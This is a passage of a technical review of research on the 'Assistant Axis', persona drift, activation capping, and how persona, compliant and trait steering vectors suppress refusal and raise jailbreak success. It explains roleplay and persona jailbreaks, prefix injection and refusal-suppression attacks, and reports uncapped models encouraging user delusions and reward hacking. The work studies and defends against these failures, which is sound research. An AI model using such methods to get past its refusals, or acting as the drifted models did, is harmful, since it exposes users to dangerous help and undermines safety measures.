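Models can also move away from the assistant persona in ordinary conversation, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed near the assistant persona when helping with code and mostly stayed near it when helping with writing. They moved away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

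A model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, so "drift" was less gradual than the word suggests. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the one before. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

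The assistant persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long sessions as coding agents. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The study measured behaviour rather than position on an activation axis, so it doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues' result.

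### Distance from the assistant and later harm

A two-turn test measured whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions from the jailbreak dataset. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

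Harmful answers very rarely followed first turns near the assistant end of the axis, but sometimes followed first turns far from it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character but gives little information about which character it has adopted. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The correlation alone can't establish even that, because the role prompt was still in the conversation during the second turn and could have affected the answer in other ways.

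Work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, also suggests that harmful characters involve more than the Assistant Axis. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions during such training prevented the broader misbehaviour. Removing only the part of those directions that did not overlap with the assistant direction worked equally well. This suggests that the effect did not come from changing the assistant persona in general, although the original directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the assistant direction.

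### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every token, including those in answers that were already safe. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection on the axis is below a set value:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection of activation $h$ onto it, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed projection. The method sets a lower limit, despite its name. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and a token's projection is 2. The smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times $v$ raises the projection by 3, to 5. A token with a projection of 8 stays at 8, whereas steering by 3 units would move it to 11.

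To set the floor, the researchers projected 912,000 answers onto the axis, including default answers and answers given with an assigned role or trait. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They did not test capping in Gemma.

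With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary, *assistant axis*. Even after a 60% cut from the original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, about 26% to 35% of the prompts would still succeed.

Performance hardly changed on four capability tests: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU Pro (knowledge), GSM8k (mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some scores rose slightly.

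Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. But Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile, which serves as the floor, is close to the average projection of the default assistant's answers. Unless the distribution is very lopsided, a large share of ordinary answers should fall below the floor for at least some tokens. Capping may therefore intervene often but still be mild because each change is small.

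### Case studies of capped conversations

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with capping. In one, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Without capping, Qwen's projection fell, and it answered unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half the runs. With capping, Qwen still played the broker but refused harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives.

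The other cases involved drift without a jailbreak. Uncapped models encouraged a user's delusions about an AI awakening and supported distressed users in withdrawing from other people. The capped models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with others. Models or researchers played all the users, and the replays kept the user's messages fixed, so these cases don't show how a real person would have reacted to the safer answers.

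### What the capping result leaves untested

The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on the same jailbreak dataset and capability tests they used to report the results. The paper describes no separate prompts for a final test. This probably didn't inflate the safety result much for this dataset, because a success rate of around 30% on 1,100 prompts has a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points. The capability results are a greater concern because EQ-Bench had only 171 problems, and the researchers summed the changes across the four tests when choosing settings, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

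A bigger limitation is that all the jailbreaks in the test were persona-based. Lu and colleagues did not test capping against optimised suffixes, code disguise, persuasive rewriting or prefilled answers. None of these attacks needs to change the model's character, so capping may offer little protection against them. Capping could also fail against some roleplay. Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers used respectable professionals, and roles such as consultant, analyst and researcher are at the assistant end of the axis. A jailbreak that casts the model as an academic might therefore leave its projection high enough that capping does nothing.

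The evaluation also doesn't measure over-refusal or how well a capped model plays harmless characters. Role-play is a particular concern because the floor limits how far a model can move towards any role, including one in a novel or a game. Good capability scores don't rule out either problem. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) added persona vectors during training to stop models from acquiring unwanted traits. Scores on MMLU hardly changed, but the vector for hallucination lowered attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points. The vector for sycophancy had small effects that differed in direction between models and safety tests, and a single jailbreak dataset could miss such differences.

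Lu and colleagues say that making capping practical for real products is an open challenge. Their experiments did not cover frontier models, models that reason before answering, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They say that repeating the work on such models would help show the way widely used products represent the assistant. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for examining models' internals, offer a public demonstration that compares a capped model with an ordinary one.

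Other researchers have adapted parts of the method to problems besides jailbreaks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses both upper and lower limits on activations to discourage models from gaming their tasks. It applies them along different directions from the original method, at a single layer, and only while the model reasons. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses role vectors and principal components to build detectors for deception and sycophancy. Neither study is a replication of the jailbreak result.

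### Different axes in different languages

Lu and colleagues computed the axis from English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeats the process in 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3 32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions translated by a model. This smaller set reproduced the published English axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

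The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one, with average similarities of 0.846 for the most common group, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for the least common. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, since two separate estimates of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621 to English despite being common on the web.

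Yoo and colleagues then tested a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. They translated it into nine languages and combined it with 315 harmful requests in each. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. The strongest steering towards the assistant cut this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This supports Lu and colleagues' steering result with a different persona prompt and in languages other than English, although the test used only one prompt and one model. No human checked the judge's ratings across languages, and the rate of harmful help doesn't show whether the remaining answers were safe or incoherent.

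The English axis steered nearly as well as each language's own axis, even though the two can point in noticeably different directions. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than the English axis did. When they steered towards the assistant, the own-language axis was slightly more protective, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 points.

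Capping could be more sensitive to language because it depends on a fixed floor. When Yoo and colleagues projected the model's default answers in each language onto the English axis, only the English average was above the English floor. Capping at that floor would therefore change the model's default state in the other 30 languages, generally by more in languages with less text on the web.

The lower projections don't by themselves show that the model is less safe in those languages. If the model represents the assistant along a different direction in some language, its projection on the English axis will be lower even when it behaves the same way. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default assistant is closer to role-play in less common languages, so a jailbreak doesn't have to move it as far. In successful jailbreaks, the average shift along the English axis was 5.7% of the typical activation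 length for the three least common languages and 8.0% for the two most common, but the confidence intervals overlap and these are few languages to compare. Harmless role-play might also show the same pattern, because default and role-play answers are generally closer together in less common languages. The researchers did not test capping in any language, so it is unknown whether a floor on the English axis would make the model safer in Swahili or just make its ordinary answers worse.

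## A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

Lu and colleagues' steering experiments did not show how much the Assistant Axis overlaps with the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured the angle between the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also computed a vector for a "compliant" persona and nearly eliminated Llama's refusals by adding it to the model's activations. They concluded that a model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it because of its persona.

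### Building the compliant vector

Zhong and Li wrote eight system prompts that tell the model to answer fully and directly, and eight that tell it to withhold information. They paired each with 15 questions and kept the coherent responses that showed the requested trait. The vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. Unlike most persona vectors, it therefore describes the model's state just before the reply.

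Several of the withholding prompts explicitly tell the model to refuse or deflect. The vector therefore partly separates answering from refusing, and whether it represents a persona is debatable. The researchers checked that similar vectors for eight other traits, such as hostile and patient, changed the tone of answers as expected, but they did not run this check on the compliant vector.

### Angles between persona, refusal and the Assistant Axis

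The researchers added the compliant vector at layer 20, where its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. They also recomputed the Assistant Axis for these models using 88 traits. The axis's similarity with the compliant vector was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and its similarity with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Similarities with a random direction were all smaller than 0.045.

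The low similarity between the axis and refusal fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering towards the assistant increased harmless answers more than refusals. But Zhong and Li did not steer along their version of the axis, so its effect on these smaller models is unknown.

They also argue that the compliant vector can't be suppressing refusal by direct cancellation, because it is far from opposite to the refusal direction. But a long enough vector can cancel refusal even if only a small part of it points the opposite way. Suppose that harmful requests are 3 units further along the refusal direction than harmless ones. Adding a vector 17 units long with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the projection by about 3 units, which is enough to erase the difference. A direct test would be to remove the refusal component from the compliant vector before adding it, much as Ball and colleagues did with the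 harmfulness component of their jailbreak vectors.

### Fewer refusals, but not many useful answers

The researchers tested 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set and sorted the responses into three classes. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase near the start. It counted as harmful compliance ("bypass") if it had no such phrase and either of two automated judges rated it harmful. They labelled everything else "degenerate" and described it as typically incoherent or off-topic. Each table cell gives the percentages of refusals, harmful compliance and other responses.

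| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9 / 46.0 / 52.1 | 28.1 / 40.9 / 31.0 |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
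| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3 | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9 |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |

The compliant vector cut Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the responses fell into the "degenerate" class. Some of these may be coherent responses, such as harmless answers or refusals without a stock phrase. A quarter of Qwen's responses were in this class before any edit, and both models still answered 50 simple harmless questions coherently with the vector added.

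The compliant answers may also have been of limited use to an attacker. A third judge scored the harmful information in each response from 0 to 3, and the steered Llama averaged 0.61. Even if the 42% of responses labelled as compliance accounted for the entire score, they would average about 1.4, where 1 means generic background and 2 means at least one substantial but incomplete detail. The 150-token limit on responses probably lowered the scores.

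Zhong and Li did not test adding a random vector of the same length. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can raise harmful compliance, though by much less than 42 points, so disruption could account for a small part of the effect.

### Does the persona act downstream of refusal?

According to Zhong and Li, a model first detects harm, then builds up a refusal signal, and finally expresses it in the late layers. They argue that the persona affects the last step because removing the compliant direction restored refusal at layers 20 and 22, but only partly at layer 24 and not at layer 18.

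Most of this pattern follows from adding the vector at layer 20. Removal at layer 18 happens before the vector is there, so it can't undo the effect. At layer 20, the removal immediately follows the addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h'' = h' - (\hat{v} \cdot h')\,\hat{v} = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

The added term $\alpha v$ cancels out, and the model continues as if the researchers had only removed the direction from its ordinary activations. The 96.8% refusal rate therefore shows that Llama doesn't need its ordinary component along this direction to refuse plain harmful requests. It provides no information about how the compliant vector suppresses refusal.

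The rows for layers 22 and 24 are more informative, because by then later layers have processed the vector. In Llama, removal recovered about 88% of the lost refusals at layer 22 and half of them at layer 24. In Qwen, it recovered all of them at layer 22 but only about a sixth at layer 24. So the vector's effect remains mostly reversible for two layers, but over the next two much of it spreads to other directions or becomes hard to reverse in other ways. Many injected vectors might behave like this wherever they enter the model. Adding the compliant vector at an earlier layer, say 10, and removing it at layer 12 would test whether the late layers are special.

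The random control is weak. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given vector by less than 2% of that vector's length, so removing it left the compliant vector almost intact. The control shows only that the removal operation doesn't restore refusal by itself. The researchers ran it only at layer 22, so the fair comparison is with 85.9%, not the 96.8% the paper uses.

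Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction back while the compliant vector was active. At layer 14, this left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, which they take as evidence that the persona blocks a refusal signal that already exists. But Llama Guard rated 98.1% of these responses unsafe, while another judge's average score for harmful information was only 0.01. Incoherent output could explain both figures. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan found that Llama Guard rated every response from one steered model a successful attack, even though only about a tenth were coherent.

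Adding the refusal direction at layer 22 raised Llama's refusals to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. With both layers, however, at least 29% of all responses contained a refusal phrase but were still unsafe according to Llama Guard. If those don't count as refusals, the rate is at most about 36%, no better than with layer 22 alone. Neither edit caused refusals of the 50 harmless questions, so adding the direction in late layers seems somewhat selective, at least when the harmless questions are simple.

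The experiments show that a vector mostly unrelated to the refusal direction can suppress refusal, and that removing it soon afterwards largely reverses the effect. They leave open whether refusal is complete before persona has any influence. They also used no jailbreak prompts, so it is still unknown whether roleplay text moves a model along the compliant direction. In the abstract ICML lists for their workshop presentation, Zhong and Li claim only that personas "can condition refusal".

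### The persona attributed to the user

A model's response may also depend on how it represents the user. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Who's asking?* by changing that representation in Llama 2 13B. They used 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound less blatant, and the unedited model responded to 39% of them.

Each user persona, such as selfish or law-abiding, had about 100 statements of identity. In one condition, these statements came before the request. In another, they were turned into yes-or-no questions, and a vector computed from the difference between the two answers was added or subtracted at one layer. The table gives the percentage of requests the model responded to.

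| User persona | Described in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Prefers coffee to tea (control) | 42 | 45 | 40 |

Subtracting the selfish vector had the largest effect, and no persona described in a prompt raised the response rate above 46%. Describing a persona in the prompt could have a considerably different effect from adding its vector. Describing the user as unlawful cut the rate to 13%, but adding the unlawful vector cut it only to 32%. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and even the coffee vector raised the rate by 6. The selfish result is suggestive, but most of the smaller differences could be noise. The judge also counted any willingness to answer as a response, whether or not the answer was harmful.

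Ghandeharioun and colleagues emphasise that persona vectors worked better than a refusal vector, which raised the rate only to 42%. But they built that refusal vector from yes-or-no questions about whether to respond, and applied it at a single layer. Removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction throughout a model had a far larger effect. The persona vectors may have done better more because this refusal vector was weak than because user personas have a strong effect.

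To find out why the persona vectors worked, the researchers copied activations from steered requests into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they subtracted the selfish vector, the model gave more innocent explanations. For example, it described a request for misinformation as a wish to write a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking. It was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" than when they added the vector. This suggests that a user persona can change how the model interprets a request before it decides whether to refuse. Personas may therefore act earlier than the last step, where Zhong and Li propose they act, although their experiment concerned the model's own character rather than the user's.

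### Roleplay in models without attention

Bosco and Srinivasan took their persona direction from real roleplay jailbreaks, so it is closer to what attackers do. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model, which carries information from earlier tokens in a running state instead of using attention. They read activations from each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream.

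Their defence adds the refusal direction whenever a detector flags a prompt as harmful. It cut the success rate of a prefix-injection attack from 98.0% to 5.0%, but only cut that of persona roleplay from 81.5% to 30.0%. Under the defence, 169 of 200 roleplay responses opened with a refusal or disclaimer, but at least 28 of those went on to comply. The researchers think the persona in the prompt pulls the answer back towards compliance as the model writes.

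They then computed the direction that the roleplay text adds to a harmful prompt. This persona direction had a cosine similarity of −0.30 with the refusal direction, so the two were mostly separate. Removing the persona direction at one layer hardly helped, leaving attack success at 79.5%. Adding the refusal direction alone reduced it to 38.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. Countering roleplay therefore seems to require both strengthening refusal and weakening the persona, which may be why neither signal alone fully explains how roleplay works.

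In Mistral 7B, a transformer, the two-part edit lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack only from 86.0% to 51.0%. It failed in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and in Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design. Steering also has no clear advantage as a defence, because returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires worked as well as adding the refusal direction.

The edit did much better on a stronger persona attack in Mistral, where applying it to the attention output cut the attack's success rate from 97.0% to 5.0%. Applying the same edit to the residual stream left every attack successful. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.76 there, compared with −0.02 at the attention output. If $c$ is the cosine between two unit directions, adding one and then removing the other leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the original addition along the first direction.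 In the residual stream that is about 42%, so removing the persona also removes more than half of the added refusal. At the attention output, nearly all of it remains. This overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because directions taken from the residual stream often damaged the output even without persona removal.

### Why the measured angles disagree

The three studies give very different angles between persona and refusal, even for the same model.

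| Study and model | What the persona vector contrasts | Cosine with refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li, Llama 3.1 8B | Answering fully and withholding | −0.18 |
| Zhong and Li, Qwen2.5 7B | Answering fully and withholding | −0.28 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | Yes and no to statements about the user | 0.59 on average |
| Bosco and Srinivasan, Falcon-Mamba 7B | Harmful prompts with and without roleplay | −0.30 |
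| Bosco and Srinivasan, Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | Harmful prompts with and without a persona attack | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan, Llama 3.1 8B, attention output | Harmful prompts with and without a persona attack | 0.08 to 0.17 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues' high average comes partly from their method. They derived both the persona and refusal vectors from yes-or-no questions, and found that vectors associated with "Yes" resembled each other whatever the question was about. Even their vectors for refusing and fulfilling requests, which should be opposites, had a positive similarity.

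In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions is negative in one study and strongly positive in another. The two studies define the persona direction differently. Zhong and Li's vector contrasts instructions to answer with instructions to withhold, so it should point somewhat away from refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan's vector captures everything the attack text adds, possibly including signs that the prompt is suspicious, which could point towards refusal. A model probably has no single angle between persona and refusal, so any claim about the angle needs to specify the contrast, the tokens and the part of the layer.

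### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering experiments can explain jailbreaks only if the states they create resemble those that prompts create. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost never exactly equals one that a prompt produces. Let $F$ be the function that computes an activation from the earlier activations and the current token, in a model with parameters $\Theta$. Steering adds a vector $v$ at every token:

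$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, \tilde{s}_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, so ordinary runs can produce only a finite set of activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Shifting one of them by a steering vector will therefore almost certainly give an activation $\tilde{r}_i$ that differs from every activation $r'_k$ that an ordinary run on another prompt could produce.

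The theorem makes this precise for difference-in-means vectors. For any two distinct prompts,

$$P_{\Theta}\big(\tilde{r}_i = r'_k\big) = 0$$

The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to find only one setting of the parameters for which the activations differ, and they construct one for each way in which two prompts can differ. Another theorem shows that even if vectors are chosen specifically to match a prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

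The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU.
- Its initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, and training takes a finite number of steps.
- The contrasting texts vary in length, and no token position contains the same token in every text of a set.

The last assumption doesn't strictly hold for chat models, because a chat template starts and ends every prompt with the same tokens. This may not matter much, since identical final tokens tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Mishra and colleagues did not extend the proof to rounded values, but experiments on a model with heavily rounded parameters gave similar results.

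A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns only exact equality. The same mathematics implies that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, even if one is a trivial rewording of the other. Shifting an activation by a billionth of its length would also make it unreachable, without noticeably changing the answer. Jailbreaks depend on whether a prompt can come close enough for the later layers to respond in the same way, which the researchers leave to future work.

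Their experiments on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters offer some evidence on this. A search algorithm recovered prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers chose the nearest available tokens instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found a jailbreak that adds text.

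They therefore also tried prompts that place up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the real request. With 32 or more examples, the smallest Llama model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without examples. This suggests that the prompts and the steering vector defeat refusal in different ways. However, a long addition to a prompt causes many changes in activations that are unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes them all. Comparing only the projections onto the refusal direction would have been more informative. Arditi and colleagues' optimised suffix, for example, lowered the activations' similarity to that direction, as steering against it does.

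### Using steering to explain a jailbreak

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could jailbreak it. One of their comparisons supports this without relying on exact equality. Llama 3 8B failed to refuse 93% of harmful requests when it was forced to begin its answer with an agreeable word, and 99% when it was steered. In a version trained to resist harmful changes to its activations, the forced opening never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. These rates come from phrase matching, which can overcount non-refusals, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

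The suggestion that no prompt can make a model behave like a steered one is too strong, because different activations can produce the same words. In the same paper's experiments, a model told to copy a steered answer reproduced the text exactly, but with different activations.

Expressing a prompt's effect as a change to the activations is easier than the reverse. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows that this is possible for any added prompt, but the change depends on the prompt, the model's weights and the answer so far. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that within one attention layer, a suitable vector can reproduce the effect of an extra prompt token on a given activation. An ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token, so it could capture the average effect of a roleplay prompt but miss how that effect varies during an answer, including the return to compliance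 that Bosco and Srinivasan observed.

A vector can also suppress refusal without being the one the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for edits at a single layer, many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Zhong and Li's compliant vector may therefore be one of many that suppress refusal in Llama, and its success doesn't show that it causes any jailbreak. To connect it with roleplay, researchers would need to test whether successful roleplay prompts raise the projection onto it more than failed ones do, and whether removing only that increase restores refusal.

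## How trait vectors raise, lower and register jailbreak success

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether a trait vector's overlap with the refusal direction helps it suppress refusal. Zhong and Li did not test this for their compliant vector, which had a small overlap. The 2026 study used vectors for nine traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and also measured how each vector changed the success of jailbreak prompts.

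### Steering along ordinary traits

Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, and five models from 2024, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B). They built each vector from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other its opposite. The vector is the difference between the mean activations at the letters of the two answers. The researchers added it at one layer, with a strength between −1.5 and 1.5, and gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each request was tested three ways: on its own, with prefix injection, and with refusal suppression, an attack that forbids apologies, disclaimers and similar wording.

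Without an attack, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With an attack, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. In the paper's leading example, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% with both that steering and an attack. The 42% is unusual, since the average change in that model over all traits and strengths was 3.3 points without an attack and 20.6 points with prefix injection.

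Steering may have a larger effect when combined with an attack because the attack brings the model closer to complying. A plain harmful request may produce such a strong refusal signal that weakening it slightly makes no difference. Once an attack has weakened the signal, the same change could be enough to make the model comply.

The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the success rate, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. Those for hostility to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AIs lowered it. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the vectors' geometry, not on what the traits mean. But what the traits mean could explain part of the geometry. A vector that points towards an objectionable answer may also carry some of the model's signal for harm, which would make refusal more likely.

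Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect, so general disruption is probably not the main cause. But Li and colleagues did not compare the trait vectors with random ones. Their judge also counted a harmless answer as a successful jailbreak if it contained misleading information, which could inflate the results for the hallucination vector. The capability scores were meant to show that steering did no general damage, but they are odd. Gemma scored 22% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing among four options, and Qwen 7B's score rose by up to 12.3 points under steering.

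### Overlap with refusal predicts the effect

To explain why some traits raise the success rate and others lower it, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model using Arditi and colleagues' method. For each trait vector $v$, they measured how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) changed with steering strength, then fitted a straight line relating this slope to the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction $\hat{r}$:

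$$s(v) = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1.5) - \mathrm{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}, \qquad s(v) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r}) + \varepsilon$$

A negative $\gamma_1$ means that vectors pointing towards refusal reduce jailbreak success and those pointing away increase it. In Qwen 32B with prefix injection, $\gamma_1$ was −193. If one trait's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, each unit of steering along it should lower success by about 19 points more.

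With prefix injection, the line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in slopes between traits (R² ≥ 0.85) in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen 3B. That exception is weak evidence about small models in general, because steering changed Qwen 3B's success rate under prefix injection by an average of only 1.4 points, which left almost nothing to predict. With refusal suppression, the R² for the same model was 0.88.

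Each line is fitted to nine traits, and some of their vectors probably resemble one another, so the fits are less reliable than their R² values suggest. Li and colleagues also infer that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with refusal, because $\gamma_1$ became steeper from Qwen 7B to 32B. But longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same pattern, because each vector was added at its original length and overlap was measured by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The average change under prefix injection was also smaller in the 32B model (12.7 points) than in the 14B model (20.6 points).

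### Removing the refusal component

A correlation across traits can't show that the overlap with refusal causes the change in success. Vectors that point away from refusal may also share something else that helps the jailbreaks, such as a tendency to make the model agree. Li and colleagues therefore used projection removal to delete the refusal component from each vector before adding the vector to the activations, much as Ball and colleagues did with harmfulness.

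This is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same trait vector that differ only along the refusal direction. It also leaves the model's own refusal signal in place, unlike projecting the refusal direction out of the activations.

The table gives the R² of the fitted line in each condition. The last column shows how much removal reduced the average change in success rate, whether that change was an increase or a decrease.

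| Model | R², no attack | R², prefix injection | R², refusal suppression | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 24.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19.1% |

Removing the refusal component consistently but modestly reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreak success. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The refusal component therefore seems to cause some of the effect, but at least three quarters of the effect remained in every model. The averages also include vectors that lowered jailbreak success, so part of the reduction came from those vectors protecting less.

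The removal also shortens each vector, which could weaken it regardless of its direction. This probably matters little in the larger Qwen models. Their $\gamma_1$ is near −190, and the success rate can change by at most 100 points across the range of strengths, so the cosines must have been fairly small. Removing such small components would shorten the vectors by less than a tenth.

The overlap predicts a vector's effect well, but removing the overlap reduces the effect only a little. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining vector may still overlap with other refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues' cones would allow, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Either way, the cosine with one refusal direction could be a good indicator of a vector's overall effect on refusal even if the vector doesn't act mainly through that component. Removing several refusal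 directions from the vectors would help test the first explanation.

The same overlap affected how models responded to harmless requests. Steering the Qwen models towards self-awareness made them refuse fewer of these requests, while steering them towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made them refuse many more. A trait vector that appears to protect a model may therefore do so partly by making it refuse more requests of all kinds. Li and colleagues measured false refusals only with the full vectors, so it is unclear whether removing the refusal component would also reduce them.

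### Formatting vectors and personality prompts

Vectors that don't represent traits can also weaken refusal. Xiong, He and colleagues (*Steering Externalities*, 2026) derived one vector from harmless requests paired with compliant and refusing openings, and another from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They tested both on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% without any attack. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

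The compliance vector should overlap with refusal, because the researchers built it from that contrast. The JSON result is more surprising. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals usually start. The JSON vector may simply make the model more likely to open with a bracket, and so less likely to open with an apology. If so, some trait vectors could help jailbreaks by changing how answers open, without making the model more willing to cause harm.

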